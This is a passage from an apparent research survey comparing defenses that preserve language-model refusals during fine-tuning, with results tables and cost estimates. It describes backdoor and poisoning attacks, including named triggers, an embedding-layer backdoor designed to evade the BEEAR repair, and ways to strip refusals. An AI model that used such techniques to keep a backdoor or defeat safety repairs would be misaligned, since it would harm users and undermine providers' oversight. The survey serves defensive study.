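Suppose, using the numbers from the two-weight repair example, that the safety examples push the weights in the direction (3, 4) and the user's examples push them toward (−2, 1). The dot product is −2, so SafeGrad adds 0.08 times (3, 4) to the user's direction and gets (−1.76, 1.32). RESTA would make the same correction if it had a measure of how much safety the update had removed. SafeGrad can calculate this amount because it has both gradients at each step.

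SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the aligned model's answer probabilities and those of the model in training. Minimizing it keeps the whole range of likely answers to a harmful request about the same, whereas ordinary training on refusals only raises the probability of one particular refusal.

With this loss, the harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% at all five poison ratios in the SafeInstr test. Average task accuracy was 93.7%, about half a point lower than without a defense.

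It is less clear how much of this success comes from removing conflicts. At a poison ratio of 0.25, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was only −0.05, so the part that SafeGrad removes is about 5% as long as the user's gradient, though it can still matter if it points the same way at every step. The comparison with SafeInstr doesn't isolate the effect of removing this part, because SafeGrad also gives the safety examples more weight. It weights them equally with the user's examples, whereas in the SafeInstr test they made up only 9% of the combined data.

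The choice of safety loss matters. With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad's harmful score was 31.5% with the ordinary refusal loss and 4.6% with the divergence, although it removed the conflicts in both cases. For entirely harmless data, the cosine similarity was slightly positive, at 0.02, so if such data weakens refusals, removing conflicts may do little to prevent it. The protection would then have to come from the safety loss.

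This protection takes a lot of computing. Yi and colleagues multiplied memory use by training time and got 27.7 gigabyte-hours, compared with 7.3 for an ordinary run. With the ordinary refusal loss, SafeGrad needed only 14.4 gigabyte-hours, but its harmful score at a poison ratio of 0.2 rose from 4.4% to 11.7%.

### Keeping updates away from safety directions

SaLoRA, which Mingjie Li and others published in 2025, sets a fixed limit before training starts. It uses a small set of harmful requests and safe answers to find the directions that a layer uses for safety. If the columns of a matrix U are unit vectors at right angles that span these directions, the allowed LoRA update is

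$$\Delta W = (I - U U^{\top})\, B A$$

where B and A are the two thin LoRA matrices and I is the identity matrix. The factor in parentheses deletes anything that the update would add along the safety directions. The user's task can use all the others.

In the May 2026 replication, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 5,000 harmless instructions. They then repeated the test after replacing 5% of the data with harmful examples. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused or answered.

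| Model | Method | Refused, harmless data | Answered, 5% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Ordinary LoRA | 95% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SaLoRA | 99% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Ordinary LoRA | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SaLoRA | 99% | 88% |

On the harmless data, ordinary LoRA did almost as well as SaLoRA, which had refusal rates of 99%. The Llama model had refused only 82% of the requests before fine-tuning, so both methods made it safer. In Seth and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on general instructions caused large losses in safety, so a similar run would be a better test of SaLoRA.

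With 5% harmful data, SaLoRA was far too weak. It lowered attack success from 96% to 84% on the Llama model and from 94% to 88% on the Qwen model. The difference on Qwen is only six requests and could be chance. Perhaps the model can learn to comply by using directions that SaLoRA doesn't protect.

### Tightening the limit when the risk rises

A fixed limit has to suit both harmless and harmful examples. In February 2026, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, proposed adaptive regularization, which changes the limit from batch to batch. At step t, the training minimizes

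$$(1 - \beta_t)\, L_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\, L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\, s_t$$

L_task is the ordinary loss on the user's examples, and L_KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities on those examples have moved from the aligned model's. The risk score s_t ranges from 0 to 1. If β ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a score of 0.1 gives the task loss 82% of the weight, and a score of 0.9 gives it 18%.

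Goel and colleagues estimate the risk in two ways. One uses a simple classifier that reads the aligned model's internal state just before it would answer. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless requests well in all the model families they tested. The other uses a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, to rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. This takes more computation but can recognize harm that depends on the answer.

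In one test of adaptive regularization, five models were fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 300 examples, all of them harmful. The models complied with about 97% of harmful requests without the defense, and with between 1.7% and 9.1% with it. The defense also worked on other sets of harmful requests. On HarmBench, for example, it lowered the average harmful score from 85.3% to 9.5%.

Adapting the limit explains only a small part of this improvement. A method with a fixed limit reduced attack success to an average of 8.8%, compared with 5.4% for adaptive regularization. The difference was greater for backdoors. After an attack on Llama-3.1-8B, requests containing the trigger succeeded 91.7% of the time without a defense, 21.0% with the fixed limit and 3.7% with the adaptive one.

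In the backdoor test, adaptive regularization also had a drawback. Half of the training data was harmful requests followed by refusals. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 3.3% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 12.3% under adaptive regularization. Presumably the tight limit also kept the model from learning the refusals. An honest customer who trains a model to label violent texts could have a similar problem. If the classifier judges only the request, those texts would look risky, and the model would learn less from them.

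### What happens when training continues

The user's task may need a long training run, which gives the harmful examples more time to affect the model. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs on film reviews with a poison ratio of 0.1. With earlier defenses, the harmful score passed 30% within the first ten epochs. In a separate 20-epoch comparison, the score was 61.4% for Vaccine, 59.8% for Booster and 52.5% for Lisa, compared with 67.8% without a defense. They used the published settings for these defenses, which might have done better if tuned for this model.

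They then trained the model on harmful examples while limiting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, although the distance from the aligned model stayed at about 0.9. Learning the harmless task without a limit moved the weights by more than 2. Distance is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a limit tight enough to stop the harmful training could also prevent the model from learning the user's task. In a similar test with hidden states, the harmful score rose from 12% to 59% while the states stayed at about the same distance from those of the aligned model.

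Lu and colleagues also questioned defenses that block particular directions. They used rank-1 LoRA, fixed one of its two vectors at random and trained only the other. All eight attempts produced a harmful score above 65%, and the weight changes were almost at right angles to each other. The researchers concluded that harmful directions are everywhere.

That conclusion goes too far. The fixed vector determines which signals the update responds to, and the trained vector determines how it changes the layer's output. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so the eight weight changes would be close to right angles even if they all changed the output in the same way. A defense might still block that shared change. The experiment does show that an attacker needs very little freedom to remove a model's refusals.

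Lu and colleagues' own defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, concentrates on the last hidden state before the model chooses a word. It stores this state for a few harmful requests, called anchors, as the aligned model processes them. During fine-tuning, it adds the loss

$$\lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h_{\theta}(x_k) - h_{\text{aligned}}(x_k) \rVert^2$$

for K anchors x_k. The earlier layers can change freely as long as the final state for these requests stays about the same.

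With eight anchors, the harmful score after 20 epochs was 5.8%, and task accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.6% without a defense. With a single anchor, the harmful score was about 6%. The defense also remained effective over 50 epochs. Its success depended heavily on the choice of layer. When the researchers applied the same loss at layer 30 of 32, the harmful score was 55.9%, presumably because the remaining layers could still turn the protected state into a harmful answer.

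One anchor may be enough because the aligned model represents harmful requests similarly. Its final states for unseen harmful requests were much closer to the anchor than those for harmless requests. The method can therefore preserve refusals only if the aligned model already has them.

The anchor directly fixes only the state from which the model chooses the first word of its answer. Li and colleagues describe earlier research which found that safety training mainly affects the first few words, which would explain why the anchor works so well. But a model could begin with a refusal, which satisfies the anchor, and then comply. Lu and colleagues tested backdoors, and their method lowered the harmful score on requests with the trigger from 65.7% to 4.7%. An attacker who knows about the anchor might still design the data to get around it.

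### What the provider must control

Most of these defenses need both safety data and control of the training code. The table summarizes what each one used and what its drawbacks were.

| Defense | Safety data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | About 50,000 to 112,000 safe examples in the tests | 14 to 20 hours to train the ranker |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 100 or more refusals | Training on safety examples throughout the run |
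| SafeInstr | Refusals equal to 2–3% of the upload | A slightly longer run |
| Lisa | A set of refusals | 2.5 times the gigabyte-hours of an ordinary run |
| SafeGrad | 10 to 200 harmful requests | 3.8 times the gigabyte-hours, or 2.0 with the ordinary loss |
| SaLoRA | A small set of harmful requests with safe answers | Twice the storage of an ordinary LoRA adapter |
| Adaptive regularization | Labeled requests for the classifier, or a judge model | Computing and storing the aligned model's answer probabilities |
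| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 1 to 8 harmful requests | 7% more computing with 8 anchors |

The figures for Lisa and SafeGrad come from Yi and colleagues. As with repair, the safety data is easy to get. The extra computation is more of a burden, because the provider has to run it for every job, including the many that would have done no damage.

Some defenses require control of the training code, which is a stricter requirement than access to the data. A customer can add refusals to their own file, but only whoever runs the training can compare gradients or change the loss at each step. OpenAI and Microsoft could add these steps without changing anything for the customer. Snowflake and Thinking Machines let customers write their own training loops, so a customer could leave the defense out.

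## Which defenses do better on the same models, and do they add up?

No kind of defense did best in every test that compared several on the same models. After harmless fine-tuning, adding a safety vector worked best where the damage was small, and methods that train the model worked better where it was large. When the uploaded data contained harmful examples, several defenses brought the harmful score back to about its original level, but some also kept the model from learning much of the user's task. There is much less evidence on combining defenses.

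### After harmless fine-tuning

In September 2026, Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to compare three approaches on four models damaged by fine-tuning on harmless data. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector to the finished weights. SafeGrad repeats the user's fine-tuning from the aligned model and removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety. Negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, trains the finished model to make a set of harmful answers less likely and uses a second set of examples to preserve the model's other abilities. The table gives the refusal rate, averaged over seven sets of harmful requests.

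| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no defense | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic had the highest refusal rate on the math model, which had lost only 2.8 points, but it was 21 to 24 points behind SafeGrad on the other three models. NPO, which also repairs the weights after the user's fine-tuning, did better than SafeGrad on both code models. The comparison therefore shows that arithmetic was weaker than further training when the damage was large, not that repair is weaker than an in-training defense.

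The reason may be that the safety vector has a fixed size. Seth and colleagues made it by training the chat model further on human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, then subtracting the original chat model's weights. Adding the vector raised the refusal rate by 19 to 21 points on each of the three 8B models. That was far more than the math model had lost, but 7 to 9 points less than the legal and code models had lost. The gain was much larger on the 3B model, at 54 points. A provider could add more of the vector to a badly damaged model, though this might reduce task accuracy.

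SafeGrad's refusal rate on the 8B model stayed between 93.6% and 95.0%. The comparison is uneven because SafeGrad starts again from the aligned model, while task arithmetic and NPO had to undo the damage in the fine-tuned models.

High refusal rates are also hard to interpret. Most of the defended models refused more often than the original chat model, which could be a sign of over-refusal. SafeTune includes a test for this, with 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming, but Seth and colleagues don't report its results for these models. They had complete measurements of ability only for the math and legal versions of the 8B model. On those two, the in-training defense scored 8.9 points higher on math and 10.1 points higher on legal questions than fine-tuning without a defense. NPO's highest refusal rates were on the code models, which lack complete ability measurements, so those rates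 could have come at the expense of coding ability.

Each result comes from a single run, and Seth and colleagues show the best refusal rate for each kind of defense, which favors methods that scored high by luck. Task arithmetic's three-point lead on the math model could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps of more than 20 points on the other models are less likely to be.

This comparison doesn't test hardening. The text attributes some of the SafeGrad results to "SafeGrad/Vaccine", but SafeTune runs Vaccine on the user's task data, starting from the chat model. Vaccine is therefore an in-training defense here, and its results are weak evidence of how safe a model hardened with Vaccine would stay after fine-tuning.

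### When the upload contains harmful examples

In October 2026, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared their repair method, SLDR, with six others on poisoned data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples of film reviews and harmful answers. The table gives averages over poison ratios of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The last column shows the gain in task accuracy, in points, over the aligned model, which had a harmful score of 1.50% and a task accuracy of 70.64%.

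| Defense | Kind | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Gain over aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.54% | 92.39% | 21.8 |
| Lisa | In-training | 1.70% | 74.17% | 3.5 |
| STAR-DSS | In-training | 1.52% | 85.48% | 14.8 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | In-training | 1.68% | 91.79% | 21.2 |
| Antidote | Repair | 1.50% | 84.86% | 14.2 |
| Panacea | Mostly repair | 5.20% | 89.29% | 18.7 |
| One-shot FT | Repair | 4.14% | 90.55% | 19.9 |
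| SLDR | Repair with a switch | 0.08% | 92.32% | 21.7 |

STAR-DSS uses a safety classifier to judge partial answers during training, so that the model learns less from the unsafe parts.

Without any fine-tuning, the aligned model has a harmful score of 1.50%, the same as Antidote's. Lisa, STAR-DSS, the Bayesian Data Scheduler and Antidote were all within 0.2 points of that score, so they differ mainly in how much of the task the model learned. Of these four, only the Bayesian Data Scheduler kept nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning. The older repair methods lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 7.5 points, a loss that SLDR's switch avoids.

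SLDR's developers ran this test and chose the settings, but random variation doesn't explain their result. Across four random seeds at a poison ratio of 0.1, SLDR's harmful score stayed between 0% and 0.2%, compared with 1.6% to 2.4% for the Bayesian Data Scheduler and 3.9% to 4.5% for One-shot FT. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-4o as the judge.

The choice of test requests is a bigger concern. The safety examples for SLDR and the requests in the main test both come from versions of BeaverTails. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used other sets of harmful requests, the older defenses did much worse:

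| Defense | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.75% | 12.50% | 11.03% |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 10.25% | 11.00% | 8.28% |
| One-shot FT | 22.50% | 17.50% | 15.52% |
| SLDR | 1.75% | 1.50% | 1.03% |

The Bayesian Data Scheduler removed about an eighth of the harmful answers on HarmBench, compared with six sevenths on BeaverTails at the same poison ratio. One-shot FT made the model worse on all three sets. SLDR's advantage therefore holds beyond the data it trained on, and the main test probably overstates how well the other two defenses protect a model.

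The ranking of the older methods also depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, Antidote lowered the harmful score from 49.4% to 7.1%, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler lowered it to 8.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 3.2% with or without the Bayesian Data Scheduler, while One-shot FT lowered it to 1.4%.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning matters even more. With full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful score was 47.7% for the Bayesian Data Scheduler, 51.1% for One-shot FT and 1.1% for SLDR. A provider that offers full fine-tuning can't rely on a ranking of defenses from LoRA experiments.

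### Why Lisa's results differ so much

Lisa, which alternates between safety examples and the user's data, shows how far results for one method can vary. Three groups tested it on the same film review task:

| Test | Model | Poison ratio | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, Lisa | Task accuracy, no defense | Task accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 92.4% | 74.5% |
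| Zhang, Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20% | 20.9% | 1.7% | 92.6% | 74.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 36.3% | 22.9% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | About 10% | 89.0% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

Lisa also did badly in SafeTune. Seth and colleagues list it among seven in-training defenses that barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and had refusal rates of 22% or less on other model families.

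The first two groups' results most likely differ because Lisa let the weights change by different amounts. A strong penalty on weight changes keeps the model close to where it started. In the SLDR test, both the harmful score and the task accuracy stayed near those of the aligned model, so the model had learned little, harmful or useful. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the model learned the task fully but also learned from the harmful examples. Lisa's developers may have intended a result between these two, but neither test found one.

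The SLDR results on other tasks fit this explanation. On grade-school math, Lisa's accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 72.1% without a defense. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could presumably already solve many of these problems, so staying close to the aligned model helped.

The starting models also differ in how much safety training they had. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extensively for safety, whereas Nguyen and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves with a much smaller dataset. Li and colleagues found that Lisa helped chat models more than the corresponding models without safety training, and they suggest that the chat models' existing refusals give Lisa a better starting point.

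But that can't explain their own weak result on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, because it is a chat model. They point to differences in scale, training budget and evaluation. Their task accuracy suggests another problem, because all three models they list scored exactly 53.0% without a defense. The reviews have only two possible labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. The models may have given almost every review the same label, or the scoring may have failed. Either way, the experiment can't show whether Lisa preserves task accuracy, and it is weak evidence about how well Lisa protects a model that has learned its task.

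SafeTune's test also differs in using harmless fine-tuning data and training for one epoch per run instead of 20. Its 22% limit on refusal rates is puzzling, because only one of the 16 models that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned without a defense had a rate that low, Llama-3.2-3B after training on code. So a method with a refusal rate of 22% or less either was tested on a similarly bad case or made the model less safe than ordinary fine-tuning would have. If the methods did make models less safe, a problem in the settings or the implementation seems more likely than a flaw in seven separate methods.

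A provider can't tell from these results how well Lisa would work on its own service. It would have to test several penalty strengths on its own model and measure both scores for each.

### What the defenses cost as jobs accumulate

Whether hardening's one-time cost pays off depends on the number of jobs. If hardening takes H hours of extra computing and another defense takes c hours per job, the two cost the same after

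$$N^{*} = \frac{H}{c}$$

jobs. Below that number, the defense with a cost per job is cheaper.

Repair by arithmetic has a very small c. On a model with 3 billion weights, Seth and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds for task arithmetic, 4.3 for SafeMERGE and 16.6 for RESTA. Booster, one of the less compute-intensive hardening methods, added 1.32 hours to safety training in its developers' experiments, enough time for about 1,100 SafeMERGE repairs. This comparison is rough because the hardware and models differ.

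Commercial safety training is much larger, so this example uses invented figures for a commercial provider. Hardening takes 1,000 extra GPU hours, a repair takes 10 GPU seconds, and an in-training defense adds 2 GPU hours to each job. The table shows the total extra GPU hours.

| Defense | 100 jobs | 1,000 jobs | 10,000 jobs | 100,000 jobs | Same cost as hardening after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
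| Hardening | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Repair | 0.3 | 3 | 28 | 278 | 360,000 jobs |
| Repair plus another safety test | 34 | 336 | 3,361 | 33,611 | About 3,000 jobs |
| In-training defense | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 500 jobs |

The third row adds the safety test that follows a repair, using an invented figure of 20 GPU minutes. This is realistic for a small model: SafeTune's seven sets contain 4,015 harmful requests, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues measured 0.31 seconds per 64-token answer on an 8B model, which comes to about 21 minutes. Testing therefore takes far longer than the arithmetic, and testing five repair strengths would take five times as long as testing one.

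The provider can also limit repair to models that fail the first test. If one job in ten fails, the cost of repair and retesting falls to a tenth, and hardening becomes cheaper than repair only after about 30,000 jobs. An in-training defense offers no such saving, because a provider that waited for a failed test before using it would have to pay for the whole training run again.

SLDR takes more computing time the more customers use the model. Its switch adds 0.017 seconds to each request, or 4.8 hours over a million requests. For a popular model, this would soon exceed the computing time needed for the repair itself.

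These calculations assume that the defenses protect equally well, which the experiments don't support. Hardening that wears off during a long training run isn't worthwhile for any number of jobs. N also includes only the jobs run on one base model, which favors repair for a service that replaces its models every few months, even though the reference copies need replacing too.

### Do combined defenses work better?

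The best evidence for combining defenses comes from Antibody, where weighting the user's examples during training cut a hardened model's harmful score by about two thirds. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't show how well the weighting works on a model with ordinary safety training, so it's unclear how much the hardening adds to the combination.

Panacea also spans two stages, but its special training achieved little without the final perturbation. There is one small example of combining repair with steering. In SafeTune's lending case, Seth and colleagues repaired the model and then steered its internal activity, which raised the refusal rate for general harmful requests from 93.5% to 97.5%.

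Li and colleagues ran five "cross-phase" experiments, each pairing an attack with defenses or a detector from a different stage of fine-tuning. None of them tested a combination of defenses. In two, the attacker used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests after a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare. Li and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with Antidote, which prunes weights, or Safe LoRA, which projects the update. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests with the trigger that the model answered before and after each repair.

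| Model | Before Antidote | After Antidote | Before Safe LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 98% | 74% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84% | 44% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 70% | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4% | 6% | 8% | 0% |

Antidote helped substantially on only one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On Llama-3.2-3B, which has no safety training, it raised compliance without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Safe LoRA was more consistent and lowered compliance on four of the five models, but usually not by much. Neither method was likely to do well on the models without safety training, because those models had few refusals to restore. The two Instruct models matter most to a provider. The backdoor still largely worked in one of them after the repairs, and the other had little of the backdoor left to remove.

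In another experiment, the attacker hid a backdoor in a LoRA adapter that changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's internal state separately. Users would then merge this adapter with one for their task. The attack's success rate started at 90% to 96%, and Safe LoRA lowered it by at most four percentage points. The fourth experiment used BEAT, a detector that looks for triggers in requests. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, BEAT detected at most 2% of the requests with the Shakespeare trigger.

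In the last experiment, Li and colleagues hardened three models with Vaccine, RepNoise or BackdoorAlign, then attacked them with EmbedX. This attack plants a backdoor in the embedding layer, where the model turns words into numbers. The backdoor worked at least 98% of the time in all nine cases. EmbedX requires direct access to the weights, so a customer who can only upload data couldn't carry it out.

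These failures are a reason to use several defenses, but they don't show that combining them would work. Li and colleagues write that Vaccine and Lisa complement each other because they act at different stages. The experiment they cite for this tested Lisa without Vaccine.

To find out whether hardening and repair add up, researchers would need to fine-tune four versions of the same model: one with neither defense, one with only hardening, one with only repair, and one with both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harmful score is 40% without a defense, 20% with hardening and 10% with repair. If each defense removes the same share of harmful answers whether or not the other is used, combining them would lower the score to 5%. If hardening prevents only damage that repair would have fixed anyway, the score would stay at 10%, and the provider would gain nothing by adding hardening.

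Combining defenses could also do worse than repair alone. A safety vector from an ordinary aligned model may not fit a hardened one, in which case the provider would need to make a new vector. Losses in task accuracy from each defense can also add up. Neither the SafeTune nor the SLDR comparison includes a model that was hardened before fine-tuning and repaired afterward.

### Starting from what the defender can access

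Seth and colleagues suggest choosing a defense based first on the defender's access to the model. A defender who controls the training run starts with an in-training defense. One who can't change the weights uses steering and filters. One with an editable finished model and matching reference copies starts with arithmetic repair, then tries Safe LoRA or NPO if the result isn't good enough. In each case, the defender tests every candidate's refusals and ability with the same tests.

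The guide quickly rules out most of the methods for someone with limited access. It helps fine-tuning providers less, because they usually meet all of these conditions. A provider following it would start with an in-training defense and run it on every job, even though a repair that took seconds gave a higher refusal rate on the math model. The provider could instead fine-tune normally, measure the loss of safety, and use arithmetic if the loss is small, or NPO or a defended training run if it is large. The SafeTune comparison doesn't show how large a loss should prompt the switch, because it covers only four models, which had lost 2.8, 28.4, 29.2 and 64.5 points.

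The guide also doesn't cover hardening, since it starts from a model that has already lost some of its safety. Seth and colleagues based it entirely on models they had damaged themselves by fine-tuning on harmless data. They leave open whether it would work for a model that someone else fine-tuned in an unknown way.

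## When does repair after fine-tuning fail?

Repair can fail unnoticed if the user's data taught the model to misbehave only in response to a trigger. Such a model may pass the same safety test before the repair and after it, whether or not the repair worked. Other failures are easier to see. A correction that is too strong can ruin the model, and one based on general safety data can miss rules that matter only in one customer's line of work.

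### Retraining can leave a backdoor in place

Li and colleagues tested whether more refusal training removes a backdoor. To plant the backdoor, they fine-tuned each of five models on 440 examples, 20 of which contained the Shakespeare-style quotation as a trigger. They then trained the models on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the share of 50 harmful test requests that each model answered.

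| Model | With trigger, before retraining | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% | 86% | 78% | 70% |

The two Instruct models matter most to a provider, because the other three are base models. Retraining did not help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the rise from 82% to 88% is only three requests and could be chance. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 to 50 safety examples, but their models had openly stopped refusing. A backdoored model still refuses plain requests, so training it on more of them probably corrects little.

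Retraining nearly removed the backdoor from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the backdoor may already have been fragile. In three other experiments in the survey, the same attack on the same model succeeded only 4%, 8% and 21% of the time before any repair.

Repair appears to have made Llama-3.2-3B less safe. The share of plain harmful requests it was counted as answering rose from 10% to 100%, and Li and colleagues conclude that it stopped refusing. But they identified refusals by keywords, so a model that had started to produce nonsense would also score 100%.

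A test without the trigger can't detect a backdoor. If a share q of the test requests contains the trigger, the test measures

$$(1 - q)\,a + q\,b$$

where a is the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests and b is the rate when the trigger is present. The provider doesn't know the trigger, so q is zero and the result is a, whatever b may be. For both Instruct models, a was 0% throughout, while b after retraining was 88% for one and 6% for the other. The provider would see no reason to repair either model. If it repaired them anyway, it couldn't tell which repair had worked.

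### Repairs aimed at backdoors

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, looked for a way to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. They compared the hidden states of backdoored models with and without the trigger, and found that in each model the trigger shifted them in roughly the same direction for different requests. BEEAR therefore searches for this shift. At a chosen layer, it looks for a single shift δ that makes the model comply with many harmful requests x_i:

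$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, \ell(\text{comply} \mid x_i, \delta) - \ell(\text{refuse} \mid x_i, \delta) \,\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on an answer, and the compliant answer can be as short as "Sure". BEEAR then trains the model to refuse even with this shift, while also training on ordinary examples to keep the model useful. It repeats the two steps until performance settles. Vaccine uses similar shifts, but it applies them before fine-tuning and uses a new one for each batch of safety examples.

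BEEAR needs no reference copy of the model, and the provider doesn't have to know whether a backdoor exists. Zeng and colleagues tested it on eight backdoored models. It lowered the success rate from over 95% to under 1% for attacks that had corrupted the human feedback used in safety training, and from 47% to 0% for a backdoor that made a model write insecure code.

In the 2026 survey, Li and colleagues got mixed results using BEEAR against the Shakespeare backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests.

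| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 0% | 60.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 21% | 1% | 30.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 55% | 88.0% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2% | 4% | – | 20.2 points higher |

BEEAR made almost no difference on Llama-3.2-1B. Li and colleagues suggest that it needs a model that refuses reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as training targets. This fits the good result on Qwen3-4B, which refused all plain harmful requests in the retraining experiment even though it is a base model.

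The run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct can't show whether BEEAR works where retraining failed. The backdoor's success rate started at 2%, compared with 82% in the retraining experiment, so there was hardly any backdoor to remove. The increase on HarmBench still suggests that running BEEAR on every model as a precaution could make some of them less safe.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist BEEAR. EmbedX, the attack on the embedding layer, limits how much its trigger disturbs the model's internal signals. Li and colleagues report that BEEAR lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 82% with these limits, compared with 44.5% after BEEAR without them.

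EmbedX also defeats most repairs that edit other parts of the model. Safe LoRA, which changes only the LoRA update, completely removed the backdoor in only one of six tests. In three others, the attack's success rate stayed at 99.8% or 100%, and in one of those three, accuracy at classifying news fell from 90% to 58%. Because EmbedX requires direct access to the weights, the danger is greatest for a company that accepts a model from an unknown source.

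### Starting from one reported failure

If someone reports a harmful answer, the provider may be able to find the trigger. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that starts from one such report. The repair needs the prompt, the harmful answer and the model's weights, but not the data that caused the problem.

Patcher first measures how strongly each piece of the prompt affects the reported answer r. If e_i is the vector that represents the i-th piece of the prompt x, its score is

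$$S_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \big(-\log p(r \mid x)\big) \big\rVert$$

A high score means that a small change to this piece of the prompt would strongly affect the probability of the answer. Patcher splits the pieces into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. In one example, a prompt about hunting endangered jaguars began with the trigger "current year: 2026". In each of 20 combinations of attack and task, this step found on average at least about 88% of the trigger, along with some harmless words.

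Patcher then inserts the suspected trigger into 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse these requests with and without the trigger. A penalty keeps the model's answers to 150 harmless requests close to what they were before. A second penalty does the same for harmful requests without the trigger, so that the model keeps its resistance to other attacks.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoors worked 91% to 99% of the time before the repair and at most 5% of the time afterward. Task accuracy fell by no more than five points. After plain fine-tuning, the backdoors still worked 78% to 99% of the time, which agrees with the survey's result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

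Patcher is good evidence that a provider can remove a backdoor once it has an example of the trigger causing a harmful answer. It suits an honest customer whose data someone else has poisoned, because that customer will want to report the problem. If the customer planted the backdoor, they won't report it, so the provider would have to catch a harmful answer through its own monitoring, after the model has given it.

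### Too much of the safety vector

A repair that is too strong can do more damage than the fine-tuning did. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. When they added the safety vector at full strength, the refusal rate fell further, to 13.5%. Accuracy on MedMCQA, a medical exam with four options per question, dropped to 20.7%, which is worse than the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

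The full-strength repair was a separate run. For their main comparison, Seth and colleagues adjusted the strength of each method:

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After medical fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic, one fifth of the vector | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
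| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMERGE had the best results overall, but on HarmBench it recovered only about half of the refusals lost in fine-tuning. RESTA reduced medical accuracy by about four points and made the model refuse fewer AdvBench requests than before the repair.

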